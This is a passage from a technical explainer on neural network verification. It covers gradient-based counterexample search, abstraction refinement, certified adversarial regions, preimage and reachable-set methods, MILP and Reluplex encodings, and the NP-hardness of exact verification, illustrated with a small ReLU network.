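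| Network | Property | Relaxed output at (1, 1) | Actual output at (1, 1) | Candidate | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | y ≤ 0.9 | 1.5 | 1 | real | false |
| ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | y ≤ 1.2 | 1.5 | 1 | spurious | true |
| 0.5 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | y ≤ 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | real | false |
| 0.6·ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | y ≤ 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | spurious | false |

Only running the network on a candidate counterexample shows whether it is real. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes a verifier that runs a more exact check on any part of the problem where its relaxation is inconclusive. The verifier then returns a validated counterexample, proves that the part contains none, or splits the part further.

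### Gradient-based search

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, searches for a counterexample by running the network itself instead of an enclosure of it. A common version for boxes works as follows:

1. Start at a point in the box, often a random one.
2. Compute the gradient of g at that point, which shows how g changes as each input coordinate rises.
3. Move each coordinate by a small fixed step in the direction that raises g.
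4. If a coordinate has left the box, set it to the nearest value inside. This is the projection.
5. Run the network at the new point. If g(x) > c, return x. Otherwise go back to step 2, or start again from another point.

The attack by Goodfellow and colleagues on the panda photograph took a single step of this kind. The method is called descent because researchers often minimise a margin instead of maximising an error. Anderson and colleagues, for example, minimise the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. An input that brings this margin to zero or less is a counterexample.

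For the example network and the property y ≤ 0.9, suppose the search starts at (0.2, 0.4) with steps of 0.1. Here x₂ is the larger input, so y = x₂ and the gradient is (0, 1). Six steps take the search to (0.2, 1), where the output is 1. This point lies in the box and its output exceeds 0.9, so it disproves the property.

A failed search is inconclusive because following the gradient can lead to a point that is only a local maximum. In the network with the reduced weight, y = 0.6x₂ wherever x₂ is larger than x₁. A search that starts at (0.2, 0.4) raises x₂ to its limit and stops at (0.2, 1), where the output is 0.6 and a small change in x₁ has no effect. It misses the point (1, 0), where the output is 1, although a search that starts at (0.8, 0.4) finds it.

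Half of the random starting points in the square lead the search to the wrong place, so ten independent starts all fail about once in a thousand attempts. For a larger network, this proportion is usually unknown. Anderson and colleagues point out that a search guaranteed to find the global minimum of the margin would itself be a sound and complete verifier.

AI² cannot refute a property. Anderson and colleagues write that it "is incomplete and cannot produce concrete counterexamples". Their own tool, Charon, first uses PGD to search for a counterexample. A failed search does not prove the property, so Charon then tries a proof by abstract interpretation. If the proof also fails, it splits the input region in two and repeats both steps on each half.

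Charon also uses failed searches. The best point the search found, and how close that point came to a violation, help determine whether Charon uses intervals or zonotopes and where it splits the region.

In a test on 585 robustness properties of image classifiers, Charon found violations of 123. Reluplex, an exact solver, found one, and ReluVal, which splits the input region but does no gradient search, found none. Reluplex and ReluVal are both complete, so they would find the violations given unlimited time, and the comparison measures only how quickly the tools find them.

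Charon is complete only up to a small tolerance δ > 0. Its basic procedure might never stop, because PGD can miss a violation however small the region becomes. The version that provably terminates accepts any point where the margin is at most δ. With δ = 0.01, it could return an input on which the correct class still wins by 0.005. Confirming that a returned input is adversarial therefore requires checking that its margin is zero or negative.

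### Refinement guided by spurious counterexamples

A spurious counterexample shows where the over-approximation is too loose, but it does not settle whether the property holds. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique from the verification of conventional systems, uses spurious counterexamples to tighten the over-approximation and then repeats the analysis.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, apply the technique to a network N with a single output. They replace N with a smaller abstract network N̄ whose output is never lower, so that N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for every input in the region. The procedure is:

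1. Merge neurons of N to obtain N̄.
2. Ask an exact verifier whether N̄(x) ≤ c on the whole region. If so, N(x) ≤ c as well, and the property holds.
3. Otherwise the verifier returns an input x with N̄(x) > c. Run N on x. If N(x) > c, x is a real counterexample.
4. If not, x is spurious. Split a merged neuron to make N̄ more precise, and return to step 2.

In the simplest case, two neurons have only positive outgoing weights, and raising the value of either raises the network's output. For each input, the merged neuron uses the larger of their two incoming weights. Its outgoing weights are the sums of theirs. If the inputs are never negative, the merged neuron's value is at least as large as that of either original neuron.

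Both ReLUs of the example network satisfy these conditions. Their incoming weights are (0, 1) and (1, −1), so the merged neuron has weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of 2. The abstract network is

N̄(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

and its maximum on the unit square is 4. This is enough to prove y ≤ 4.5 at once. For y ≤ 1.2, the exact verifier might return (0.95, 0.2), where N̄ outputs 2.3 and N only 0.95, so the counterexample is spurious. Splitting the merged neuron restores the original network, for which the exact verifier proves the property. For y ≤ 0.9, the same input would have been a real counterexample.

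In a larger network, the algorithm has many neurons to choose from when splitting. In an example by Elboher and colleagues, one merged neuron replaces three, with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). The merged neuron takes the largest weight for each input, which gives it the weights (4, −1). At the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the original neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has the value 4. For each original neuron and each input, the algorithm multiplies the change in weight by the change in the neuron's value. The largest product is 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 4 for the third, so the algorithm separates the first neuron from the other two.

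Networks usually mix positive and negative weights, so the method first divides neurons into copies that each affect the output in one direction. This can make the network up to four times as large before merging begins. The loop always ends if the exact verifier does, because after enough splits N̄ becomes equivalent to N. The method can return counterexamples because of the exact verifier and the check against N.

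Elboher and colleagues tested neuron merging with the exact verifier Marabou and allowed 20 hours per problem. Of 90 problems for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, their method solved 58 and Marabou alone solved 35. On the problems both solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. On 900 robustness properties of the same networks, the median time for problems both solved fell from about 15 seconds to 0.026, but the new method solved only 805, compared with 893 for Marabou alone. So merging neurons often saves a lot of time, but it prevents Marabou from solving some problems it could have solved alone.

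Later systems build the abstract network differently. The system in *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) can merge neurons or replace a neuron with a constant bound on its value. In one of the paper's examples, the original network outputs 5 for a certain input. Merging two neurons raises the output to 15, while fixing one neuron at its upper bound raises it only to 7. The paper reports that its system is 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than that of Elboher and colleagues.

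*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) removes the connections into some neurons and treats those neurons as extra inputs with known bounds. This method reduced Marabou's running time by an average of 15.7%. The CORA toolbox also refines a smaller network step by step. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses CORA to build abstract networks.

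### Refining the bounds of the original network

Refinement can also keep the original network and tighten its bounds. Yang, Li and colleagues do this without a concrete counterexample by adding the violation to the constraints from DeepPoly and examining the set of all points that satisfy both.

In their example, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the network outputs y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5). The property is y₂ > y₁. DeepPoly gives −0.5 as a lower bound for y₂ − y₁, so the first attempt fails. The refinement then proceeds as follows:

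1. Assume that the property is violated, so y₂ ≤ y₁. Together with the chord for y₁, this implies x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3.
2. Linear programming then limits x₁ to [−1, 0], x₂ to [−1, −2/3] and the unstable ReLU's input x₁ − x₂ to [−1/3, 1]. This input previously ranged over [−2, 2].
3. With these tighter ranges, DeepPoly gives y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.25, which contradicts the assumption.

The violation is therefore impossible, and the property holds. Without the contradiction, the result would have remained unknown, because this method is incomplete.

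Li and colleagues instead use a spurious counterexample to choose which neuron a complete verifier should split on. The verifier creates one subproblem in which the chosen ReLU's input is negative and another in which it is not, which removes that neuron's relaxation error from both. In their illustration, neuron A's input ranges over [−2, 18] and neuron B's over [−4, 4]. At the spurious counterexample, A's input is 8 and B's is 0, so the chord lies 1 above the ReLU for A and 2 above it for B. If both neurons affect the output equally, splitting B removes more of the relaxation error at that point, although a rule based on width would split A.

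On one deep classifier of small colour photographs, their rule needed an average of 8 splits, compared with 1,699 for a standard rule that does not use the spurious counterexample. On a wider network, the median fell from 5 to 4, but the average rose from 33,533 to 52,884 because a few problems became much harder. They also tested a version of their rule that measures the gaps at the centre of the region instead of at the spurious counterexample. It averaged 11 splits on the deep network and 79,847 on the wide one. Most of the improvement on the deep network therefore came from other parts of the rule, while the spurious counterexample made a larger difference on the wide network.

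*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) has the verifier start with the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a real counterexample. This can save a lot of time if the property is false, because the verifier can stop at the first violation. If the property is true, the order matters less, because the proof has to cover every subproblem.

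## Using bounds to prove that adversarial inputs exist

An over-approximation that contains both allowed and forbidden outputs leaves a property undecided. If all the outputs in it are forbidden, the property is false, because the over-approximation includes every output the network can actually produce. The outputs cannot all be forbidden over a region that includes an input the network handles correctly, as a robustness box normally does at its centre, but they can all be forbidden over a small part of it.

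### Certifying a box of counterexamples

Let B be a non-empty box inside the input region X, A the set of outputs that the analysis computes for B, and F the set of forbidden outputs. If A ⊆ F, every input in B is a counterexample. For a property g(x) ≤ c, the verifier computes a lower bound on g over B. If this bound exceeds c, then g(x) > c for all x in B, by the same induction argument that justifies safety proofs.

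The property y ≤ 0.9 is false for the example network, and bounds on the box [0.95, 1] × [0, 0.05] can prove it. On this box, z₁ = x₂ lies in [0, 0.05] and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.9, 1], so both ReLUs are stable. DeepZ and DeepPoly obtain y = x₂ + (x₁ − x₂) = x₁, whose lower bound is 0.95, so every input in the box violates the property. Interval analysis gives [0.9, 1.05] for y, which doesn't prove a violation because the property permits an output of exactly 0.9. On the smaller box [0.98, 1] × [0, 0.02], interval analysis gives a lower bound of 0.96, which does prove one.

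Every counterexample has a box of this kind around it. Since g is continuous, inputs close enough to a counterexample also violate the property, and the computed bounds approach the true values as the box shrinks. Abstract interpretation can therefore confirm any attack, given a small enough box. But it does not provide a way to find that box, and we chose this one because we already knew that the network computes the larger of its inputs.

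A single counterexample from a gradient-based search refutes the property. A certified box also shows that the attack still works after small changes to the input, such as those a camera might introduce.

### Regions built from attacks

Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, present a tool named PARADE that searches for large certified boxes. It starts with a box that is too large and shrinks it:

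1. Run an attack many times to collect adversarial images with the same wrong label, and fit a box around them. This box usually contains harmless images as well.
2. Use DeepPoly to compute a linear lower bound L(x) on the wrong label's score minus the score of its closest rival. If L is positive on the whole box, every image in it is adversarial, and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, shrink the box until the minimum of L is closer to zero by a chosen fraction. A linear program finds the box with the largest total width that achieves this. Return to step 2.

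For example, if the minimum of L is −10, PARADE might require the next box to raise it only to −6.5. Raising it to zero at once would give a certified box, but probably one smaller than necessary, because DeepPoly's bounds also tighten as the box shrinks.

Dimitrov's group tested PARADE on five classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The attack succeeded for 194 pairs of an image and a wrong label, and PARADE certified a region of more than 1,000 adversarial images for 193 of them. A simpler method that moves all sides of the box inwards by the same amount did so for 141. On the largest network, with about 62,000 neurons, the median region contained about 10⁵⁷³ images, and PARADE took around two minutes per region.

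The count is so large mainly because each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. 10⁵⁷³ images correspond to an average of only about 1.5 possible values per number. The attack could change each number by about two brightness steps in either direction, which allows up to 10²¹⁴⁷ images.

PARADE can also certify ranges of rotation, scaling and similar changes. In one test on photographs, its median region contained more than 10⁵⁹⁹ images.

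The proof matters because sampling can mislead about such a region. Dimitrov and colleagues also ran a method that accepts a region if at least 90% of sampled images are adversarial. It returned 24 regions, and on average 95.5% of the samples in them were adversarial. They then sampled a small part of each region, in the corner nearest the original image. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half the samples were adversarial, and in 9 none were.

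PARADE needs an attack to find the first adversarial images and a verifier precise enough to certify the box. According to the paper, such verifiers did not yet scale to datasets with much larger images, such as ImageNet.

### Sets of inputs derived from linear bounds

Bounds can also show where the counterexamples are. The preimage of a set of outputs consists of all inputs in X that the network maps into that set, so the preimage of the forbidden outputs is the set of all counterexamples. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approximates preimages from inside and outside. It extends the method of *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), which computed only inner approximations.

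Suppose a method such as CROWN or DeepPoly gives a proven lower bound g(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in X. Then every x in X with a·x + b > c also satisfies g(x) > c, so it is a proven counterexample to the claim that g(x) ≤ c on X. Finding counterexamples this way doesn't require anyone to supply a box of inputs first.

How large the set is depends on the relaxation. For an unstable ReLU, every line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. On the example network, with the unit square as input region and the property y ≤ 0.9, different choices give different sets:

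| Lower bound on h₂ | Resulting bound on y | Proven counterexamples | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ ≥ z₂ | y ≥ x₁ | x₁ > 0.9 | 10% |
| h₂ ≥ 0 | y ≥ x₂ | x₂ > 0.9 | 10% |
| h₂ ≥ 0.5z₂ | y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | x₁ + x₂ > 1.8 | 2% |
| True set | y = max(x₁, x₂) | x₁ > 0.9 or x₂ > 0.9 | 19% |

PREMAP adjusts α by gradient ascent to make the set as large as possible.

Upper bounds can prove that some inputs are safe. DeepPoly's bound y ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 proves that y ≤ 0.9 wherever x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.8, which is 32% of the square. The lower bound y ≥ x₁, from the same pass, proves that 10% of the inputs violate the property, which leaves 58% undecided.

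To reduce the undecided part, PREMAP splits the region and computes new bounds for each piece. It can cut an input's range in half or split on the sign of an unstable ReLU's input. In the example network, splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ makes the bounds exact in both pieces, and the two resulting sets together cover the full 19%. PREMAP can stop after any number of splits and return a valid set, though Zhang and colleagues report that this set was often empty early in a run.

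Cutting every one of d inputs in half creates 2ᵈ pieces, so for images PREMAP splits on ReLUs instead. It still performed poorly on convolutional networks, which have many more ReLUs. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with PREMAP2. The new version gives priority to ReLUs whose relaxation loses the most precision, whereas PREMAP chose those that divided a set of sample inputs evenly. It also tightens the bounds on earlier layers after each split. PREMAP2 was at least ten times faster than PREMAP on control tasks, and it completed about three times as many nontrivial image tasks within the ten-minute limit.

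The image tasks concern patch attacks, in which an attacker can change a small rectangle of the image to any colours, for example by putting a sticker on a traffic sign. PREMAP2 estimates the share of possible patches for which the network's answer is provably correct. The patches ranged from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels in 32 × 32 images, so only 27 to 108 of the 3,072 colour values varied.

The tools prove that every input in an inner set has the stated property, but they estimate the set's size from random samples. If PREMAP2 reports that an inner set fills 30% of the region, that percentage is an estimate. Björklund and colleagues added confidence intervals, which were less than one percentage point wide for most of their tasks with 2,000 samples.

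### Working backwards through a control system

When a network steers a vehicle, an error may not cause a violation until several steps later. An engineer can then look for the states from which the vehicle is certain to enter some target set. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute subsets of these states for systems with nonlinear dynamics.

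They certify each set with a forward over-approximation. If the computed set of next states, which accounts for every permitted disturbance, lies entirely inside the target, then every state in the box reaches the target. PARADE uses the same containment test for its regions, with the forbidden outputs in place of the target.

CRISP, the best of their three ways to propose a box, starts with an outer set that contains every state from which the target is reachable. It samples states from this set, keeps those that are certain to reach the target, and finds the largest box inside their convex hull. If the samples miss a gap in the true set, the forward analysis rejects the box, and CRISP tries again inside that box.

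FABRIC uses inner sets to prove that a system will reach its goal. It over-approximates the states the system can be in after some number of steps and checks that they all lie in an inner set computed backwards from the goal. If they do, the system is certain to reach the goal. The same calculation with forbidden states as the target would give states from which failure is certain, and finding one of these among the starting states would refute safety. For forbidden states, FABRIC instead computes outer sets, which can prove that the system never reaches those states.

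In tests with five backward steps, CRISP found inner sets for a cart, a car and an aircraft. The group's reimplementation of an earlier tool, BURNS, found larger sets for the cart but none for the other two. CRISP took 9 to 14 seconds for the cart, which has four state variables, but about 90 minutes for the aircraft, which has six. On the car, proving that the system reaches its goal and avoids forbidden states was 2.2 to 3.7 times faster with FABRIC than with forward analysis alone. On the aircraft, FABRIC took about twice as long as forward analysis alone, and on the cart the backward steps took more time than they saved.

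### Under-approximating the reachable set

A verifier can also refute a property with an under-approximation of the reachable set. The outputs of a few test runs are one example, but a continuous range covers infinitely many outputs.

In *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems*, Goubault and Putot (2021) distinguish the two kinds of approximation by the order of the claim. A set Z is an over-approximation if for every input x there is a z in Z with f(x) = z, and an under-approximation if for every z in Z there is an input x with f(x) = z.

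The basic method uses bounds on the slope. For f(x) = x² − x on [2, 3], f(2.5) = 3.75 at the centre, and the slope 2x − 1 lies between 3 and 5. Moving 0.5 to the right therefore raises f by 1.5 to 2.5, and moving 0.5 to the left lowers it by 1.5 to 2.5. Since f is continuous, it takes every value in the inner range [2.25, 5.25] and none outside the outer range [1.25, 6.25]. The true range is [2, 6]. The inner range includes values above 5, which refutes f(x) ≤ 5. The outer range proves f(x) ≤ 6.5, since it has no values above 6.25.

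The inner range relies on an over-approximation of the slope. If the analysis had shown only that the slope lies between 1 and 8, the inner range would shrink to [3.25, 4.25], while the outer one would grow to [−0.25, 7.75]. If the analysis could not rule out a slope of zero, the inner range would be the single value 3.75. The formula assumes that f is differentiable, so it does not apply directly to ReLU networks. Inactive ReLUs would also make it imprecise, because their slope is 0.

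If a function has several outputs, each output can cover its range without every combination of outputs occurring. For example, if two outputs both equal x, and x ranges over [0, 1], each output covers [0, 1]. The square [0, 1]² over-approximates the set of output pairs but does not under-approximate it, because the pair (0, 1) never occurs. Goubault and Putot assign each input to one output. They then require that varying an output's assigned inputs is enough to cover its range, whatever values the other inputs take. This guarantees that every combination of outputs in those ranges occurs.

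*UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a tool for ReLU networks, avoids slopes by following one on/off pattern at a time. It represents a set of values by its corners. Applying an affine layer to the corners gives the layer's exact output set. If a neuron is negative at some corners and positive at others, the tool randomly chooses one side and replaces each corner on the other side with a point on an edge or diagonal where the neuron's value is zero. The new shape lies entirely on the chosen side, where the ReLU is affine, so every point in it is reachable.

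On the example network, the corners of the unit square map to (z₁, z₂) = (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0). Only (1, −1) has a negative coordinate. If the tool chooses the positive side, it can replace this corner with (0.5, 0), the midpoint between it and (0, 1). The outputs y = h₁ + h₂ at the resulting corners are 0, 1, 0.5 and 1. Every output between 0 and 1 is therefore reachable, so y ≤ 0.9 is false.

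Liang's group tested UR4NNV on 44 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a property. The exact verifier Marabou showed that the property was false in 43 pairs and true in one. UR4NNV refuted 39 of the 43, with a limit of one minute per run. The three over-approximating methods in the comparison settled none of the 44, but this is weak evidence about their quality because they cannot refute properties and could have settled only the one true case.

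The figure of 39 also somewhat overstates the method's performance, because it counts a property as refuted if any one of 20 random runs succeeded. The experiments did not include gradient-based search, the obvious alternative for finding violations quickly.

When UR4NNV finds no violation, it reports that the property holds with a "confidence level", which is the share of sampled outputs that lie in the convex hull of all the sets it has computed. For three properties, the level settled at about 80%, 40% and 40%. This level is not the probability that the property is true, and even 100% would not be a proof, because both the samples and the sets could miss a rare forbidden output.

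UR4NNV is more useful as a first step before an exact verifier. Marabou alone took 52,515 seconds to settle the 44 problems. When Liang and colleagues ran UR4NNV first and gave Marabou only the remaining problems, the total fell to 10,861 seconds.

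## Exact verification: constraint solving and exact reachable sets

Given enough time, an exact verifier such as Marabou returns either a proof or a counterexample for every property. The graph of a ReLU consists of two straight parts: "on", where the output equals the input, and "off", where the output is 0. The verifier keeps track of which part applies instead of enclosing an unstable ReLU in a larger shape.

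Once every ReLU is fixed on or off, the network is a single affine function. The inputs that produce a given on/off pattern form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*. Maximising an affine function over a polyhedron is a linear program, which can be solved exactly in reasonable time. The maximum error over the whole input region is the largest of the maxima for each pattern. The example network has two patterns on the unit square, because only one of its ReLUs is unstable. A network with k unstable ReLUs can have up to 2ᵏ patterns.

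### One binary variable for each unstable neuron

A mixed-integer linear program maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. Let d be the input of an unstable ReLU, with bounds l < 0 < u, and let r be its output. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode r = ReLU(d) as

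r ≥ 0, r ≥ d, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ d − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

The binary variable a records whether the ReLU is on. If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force r = 0, so r ≥ d implies d ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force r = d, so r ≥ 0 implies d ≥ 0. The constraints therefore admit exactly the points on the graph of the ReLU. Stable neurons need no binary variable.

In the example network, the unstable ReLU has d = x₁ − x₂ and r = ReLU(d), which earlier sections called z₂ and h₂. Its bounds are −1 and 1, so the constraints are

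r ≥ 0, r ≥ d, r ≤ a, r ≤ d + 1 − a.

The solver maximises y = x₂ + r over the unit square:

1. If a = 0, then r = 0 and y = x₂, which is at most 1.
2. If a = 1, then r = x₁ − x₂ and y = x₁, which is also at most 1.

The optimum is 1, the true maximum, which proves y ≤ 1.2. The solver also returns an input that attains this maximum, such as (1, 0), which is a counterexample to y ≤ 0.9. We have now answered all three questions from the first section with one calculation.

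Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the exact encoding into the triangle relaxation. Adding the two upper bounds on r gives 2r ≤ d + 1, which is the chord r ≤ 0.5d + 0.5. At the input (1, 1), d is 0, and a = 0.5 allows r to be 0.5, so y reaches 1.5. Requiring a to be a whole number is enough to lower the bound on y from 1.5 to 1.

A solver typically starts with this relaxation, which allows fractional values, and obtains a maximum of 1.5. It then fixes a at 0 and at 1 and obtains 1 both times. In a problem with many binary variables, it can discard a partial choice of values as soon as the relaxed maximum for that choice is no better than a solution it already has. The solver therefore avoids solving a separate linear program for many patterns.

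The encoding needs values for l and u from a sound analysis. Any valid bounds lead to the same answer, but tight ones make more neurons stable and bring the relaxation closer to the ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues compute intervals first and use slower linear programs only for the neurons that still look unstable. On one classifier of handwritten digits, their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. Using linear programs from the start raised this to 7.8 seconds. Some earlier verifiers used symmetric limits −M and M in the encoding, where M is the larger of −l and u. With those limits, the average rose to 4,598 seconds. For a neuron with range [−1, 9], the symmetric limits are −9 and 9, which raise the chord's height above the ReLU at zero from 0.9 to 4.5.

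### Reluplex and the search for a satisfying assignment

A verifier can also find a counterexample by searching for values that satisfy the network's equations, the limits of the input box and the negation of the property, without maximising anything. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver of this kind that waits as long as it can before fixing a ReLU as on or off.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. The simplex method assigns a value to each variable and repeatedly corrects values that are out of bounds, while keeping all the equations true. Reluplex uses separate variables for each ReLU's input and output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input. It corrects these mismatches the same way it corrects out-of-bounds values.

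To refute y ≤ 0.9 for the example network, an engineer can ask for an input with y ≥ 0.95. The equations are y = x₂ + r and d = x₁ − x₂, and r must equal ReLU(d). A possible search is:

1. Start with every variable at 0. The equations hold, but y is too low.
2. Raise y to 0.95 by raising r to 0.95. Every variable is now within its bounds, but r should be ReLU(0) = 0.
3. Raise d to 0.95 to match r, which also raises x₁ to 0.95.
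4. Every constraint now holds. Return the input (0.95, 0).

The search found a counterexample without splitting into cases.

Every satisfying assignment Reluplex returns is a real counterexample, because Reluplex returns one only when each ReLU's output variable equals the ReLU of its input variable. All the values in the assignment are therefore those the network computes at that input. Running the example network on (0.95, 0) gives 0.95, the value of y in the assignment. A solution to the triangle relaxation may be spurious because r can differ from ReLU(d).

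For the true property y ≤ 1.2, repairs can never succeed, because no input gives an output above 1.2. Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits into two cases once the count reaches five. If d ≤ 0, then r = 0 and y = x₂. If d ≥ 0, then r = d and y = x₁. In both cases y is at most 1, which contradicts y > 1.2, so the property holds.

Each split also tightens the bounds on other neurons. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the others. Reluplex can also trace a contradiction to the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits is responsible, the solver undoes the last three together instead of exploring their alternatives one by one.

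Reluplex was tested on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. It proved that 41 of them obey the rule for distant intruders described earlier, and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took almost 110 hours in total. Under another rule, if the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should advise either the same turn or no turn. Reluplex found an input for which a network violates this rule, confirming a fault engineers had already seen in simulations.

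General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on eight simple queries that each had a solution. Reluplex solved each query in under 100 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, solved three within four hours, and none of the four general satisfiability solvers solved more than two.

### Exact reachable sets

Instead of searching for one violation, a verifier can compute the reachable set itself. The Neural Network Verification tool, or NNV, does this with star sets. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, a 2023 paper that uses the tool, defines a star by a centre c, some basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ and a condition P. The star contains every point

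c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose coefficients α₁, …, αₘ satisfy P.

For the networks considered here, P is a list of linear inequalities. If P requires only that each coefficient lie between −1 and 1, the star is a zonotope. Further inequalities can cut off parts of the zonotope.

*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the tool passes stars through a network one layer at a time. An affine layer changes the centre and the basis vectors but not P. At an unstable ReLU, the tool splits the star in two. It adds the inequality z ≥ 0 to one part and keeps the neuron's value there, and it adds z ≤ 0 to the other part and sets the neuron's value to 0. Each part is still a star, so the result for a whole network is a union of stars.

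For the example network, the coefficients can simply be the two inputs:

1. The unit square is a star with coefficients x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1.
2. The affine layer gives z₁ = x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.
3. The first ReLU is stable. The second splits the star into a part with x₁ ≥ x₂ and a part with x₁ ≤ x₂.
4. In the first part y = x₂ + x₁ − x₂ = x₁, and in the second y = x₂. Both have the range [0, 1].

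The union of the two ranges is [0, 1], exactly the reachable set.

This procedure is abstract interpretation with a domain that can represent each layer's output exactly. The abstract elements are finite unions of stars, and each transformer satisfies f(γ(a)) = γ(f#(a)), whereas soundness requires only that the left side be contained in the right. Since equality holds at every layer, the final union equals the reachable set by induction. The barrier theorems for convex relaxations do not apply, because a union of stars need not be convex.

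The exact analysis also keeps the link between outputs and inputs. At each unstable neuron, DeepZ adds a new noise symbol that can take values no input produces. Splitting a star adds an inequality but no new unknown, so the coefficients still describe the network's inputs.

To find the counterexamples, the verifier adds the inequality g > c to each star in the final union and keeps the coefficients that satisfy it. For the property y ≤ 0.9, the first star gives the inputs with x₁ > 0.9 and x₁ ≥ x₂, and the second gives those with x₂ > 0.9 and x₂ ≥ x₁. Each set fills 9.5% of the square, and together they contain every counterexample. Exact stars compute such sets exactly, while PREMAP approximates them from inside and outside.

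An engineer can use a complete set to find the conditions under which a system fails. In one of Tran and colleagues' tests, a network controls the speed of a car, and the car in front brakes suddenly. With a simple linear model of the two cars, the system kept a safe distance when the car in front started fast enough, but was unsafe when its initial speed was below 27 metres per second. NNV can compute all the starting states that lead to a violation.

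They also compared the methods on a rule that the ACAS Xu networks must never advise "do nothing" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. The times below are totals for all 45 networks.

| Method | Proved safe | Violation found | Unknown | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 1 | 0 | 44 | 5 seconds |
| Approximate stars | 32 | 0 | 13 | 19 seconds |
| Exact stars | 42 | 3 | 0 | 470 seconds |
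| Reluplex | 42 | 3 | 0 | 11,880 seconds |
| ReluVal | 42 | 3 | 0 | 27 seconds |

Approximate stars enclose the results of each unstable ReLU in one star instead of splitting. They were fast and gave an answer for most networks, but only the complete methods found the three violations. ReluVal, which splits the input region, was much faster than exact stars, so an engineer who only needs to know whether a property holds for these networks has little reason to compute the whole reachable set.

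An earlier exact method in NNV, based on ordinary polyhedra, ran out of time on most of the networks. It repeatedly converted each shape between a list of its corners and a list of its sides, a step that is slow in many dimensions and that stars avoid.

Exact stars are still in use. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 competition entrants included NNV and its Python successor n2v, which can both compute exact sets. NNV usually tries random simulations and looser enclosures first and uses exact analysis only if these fail. Its latest version, described in *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), also has a mode that gives only a probabilistic guarantee, for problems where a definite answer would take too long.

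### Why exact answers can take exponential time

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that someone with a suitable hint can quickly confirm that a counterexample exists, and that a fast method for finding counterexamples would give fast methods for thousands of other problems widely believed to have none. Every known exact verifier takes exponential time on some networks.

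To prove that a problem is this hard, computer scientists translate a known hard problem into it. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a translation built from the same kind of ReLU as the example network. Take a set of points, some of which are joined by edges, and divide the points into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard. For the network, give each point i an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and for each edge between i and j add

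ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|

to the output. If every input is 0 or 1, the inputs describe a division into two groups, and the output counts the edges between them. Intermediate values cannot increase the maximum. When one input varies and the others stay fixed, the output is a convex function of that input, so it is largest at 0 or 1. The network's maximum on the unit box is therefore the largest possible number of edges between the groups. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether g(x) ≤ c would solve the original problem quickly.

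If three points are all joined to one another, two of them must share a group, so the maximum is 2. The triangle relaxation gives 3, because at the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) it allows each ReLU to output 0.5. Each edge then contributes 1, although the network outputs 0 there. For any set of points, the relaxed bound is the total number of edges, whatever the best division is.

Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-completeness with Reluplex. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Each variable becomes a network input, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found errors in both halves of the proof and repaired them. To exclude inputs far from 0 and 1, the original construction requires

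ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

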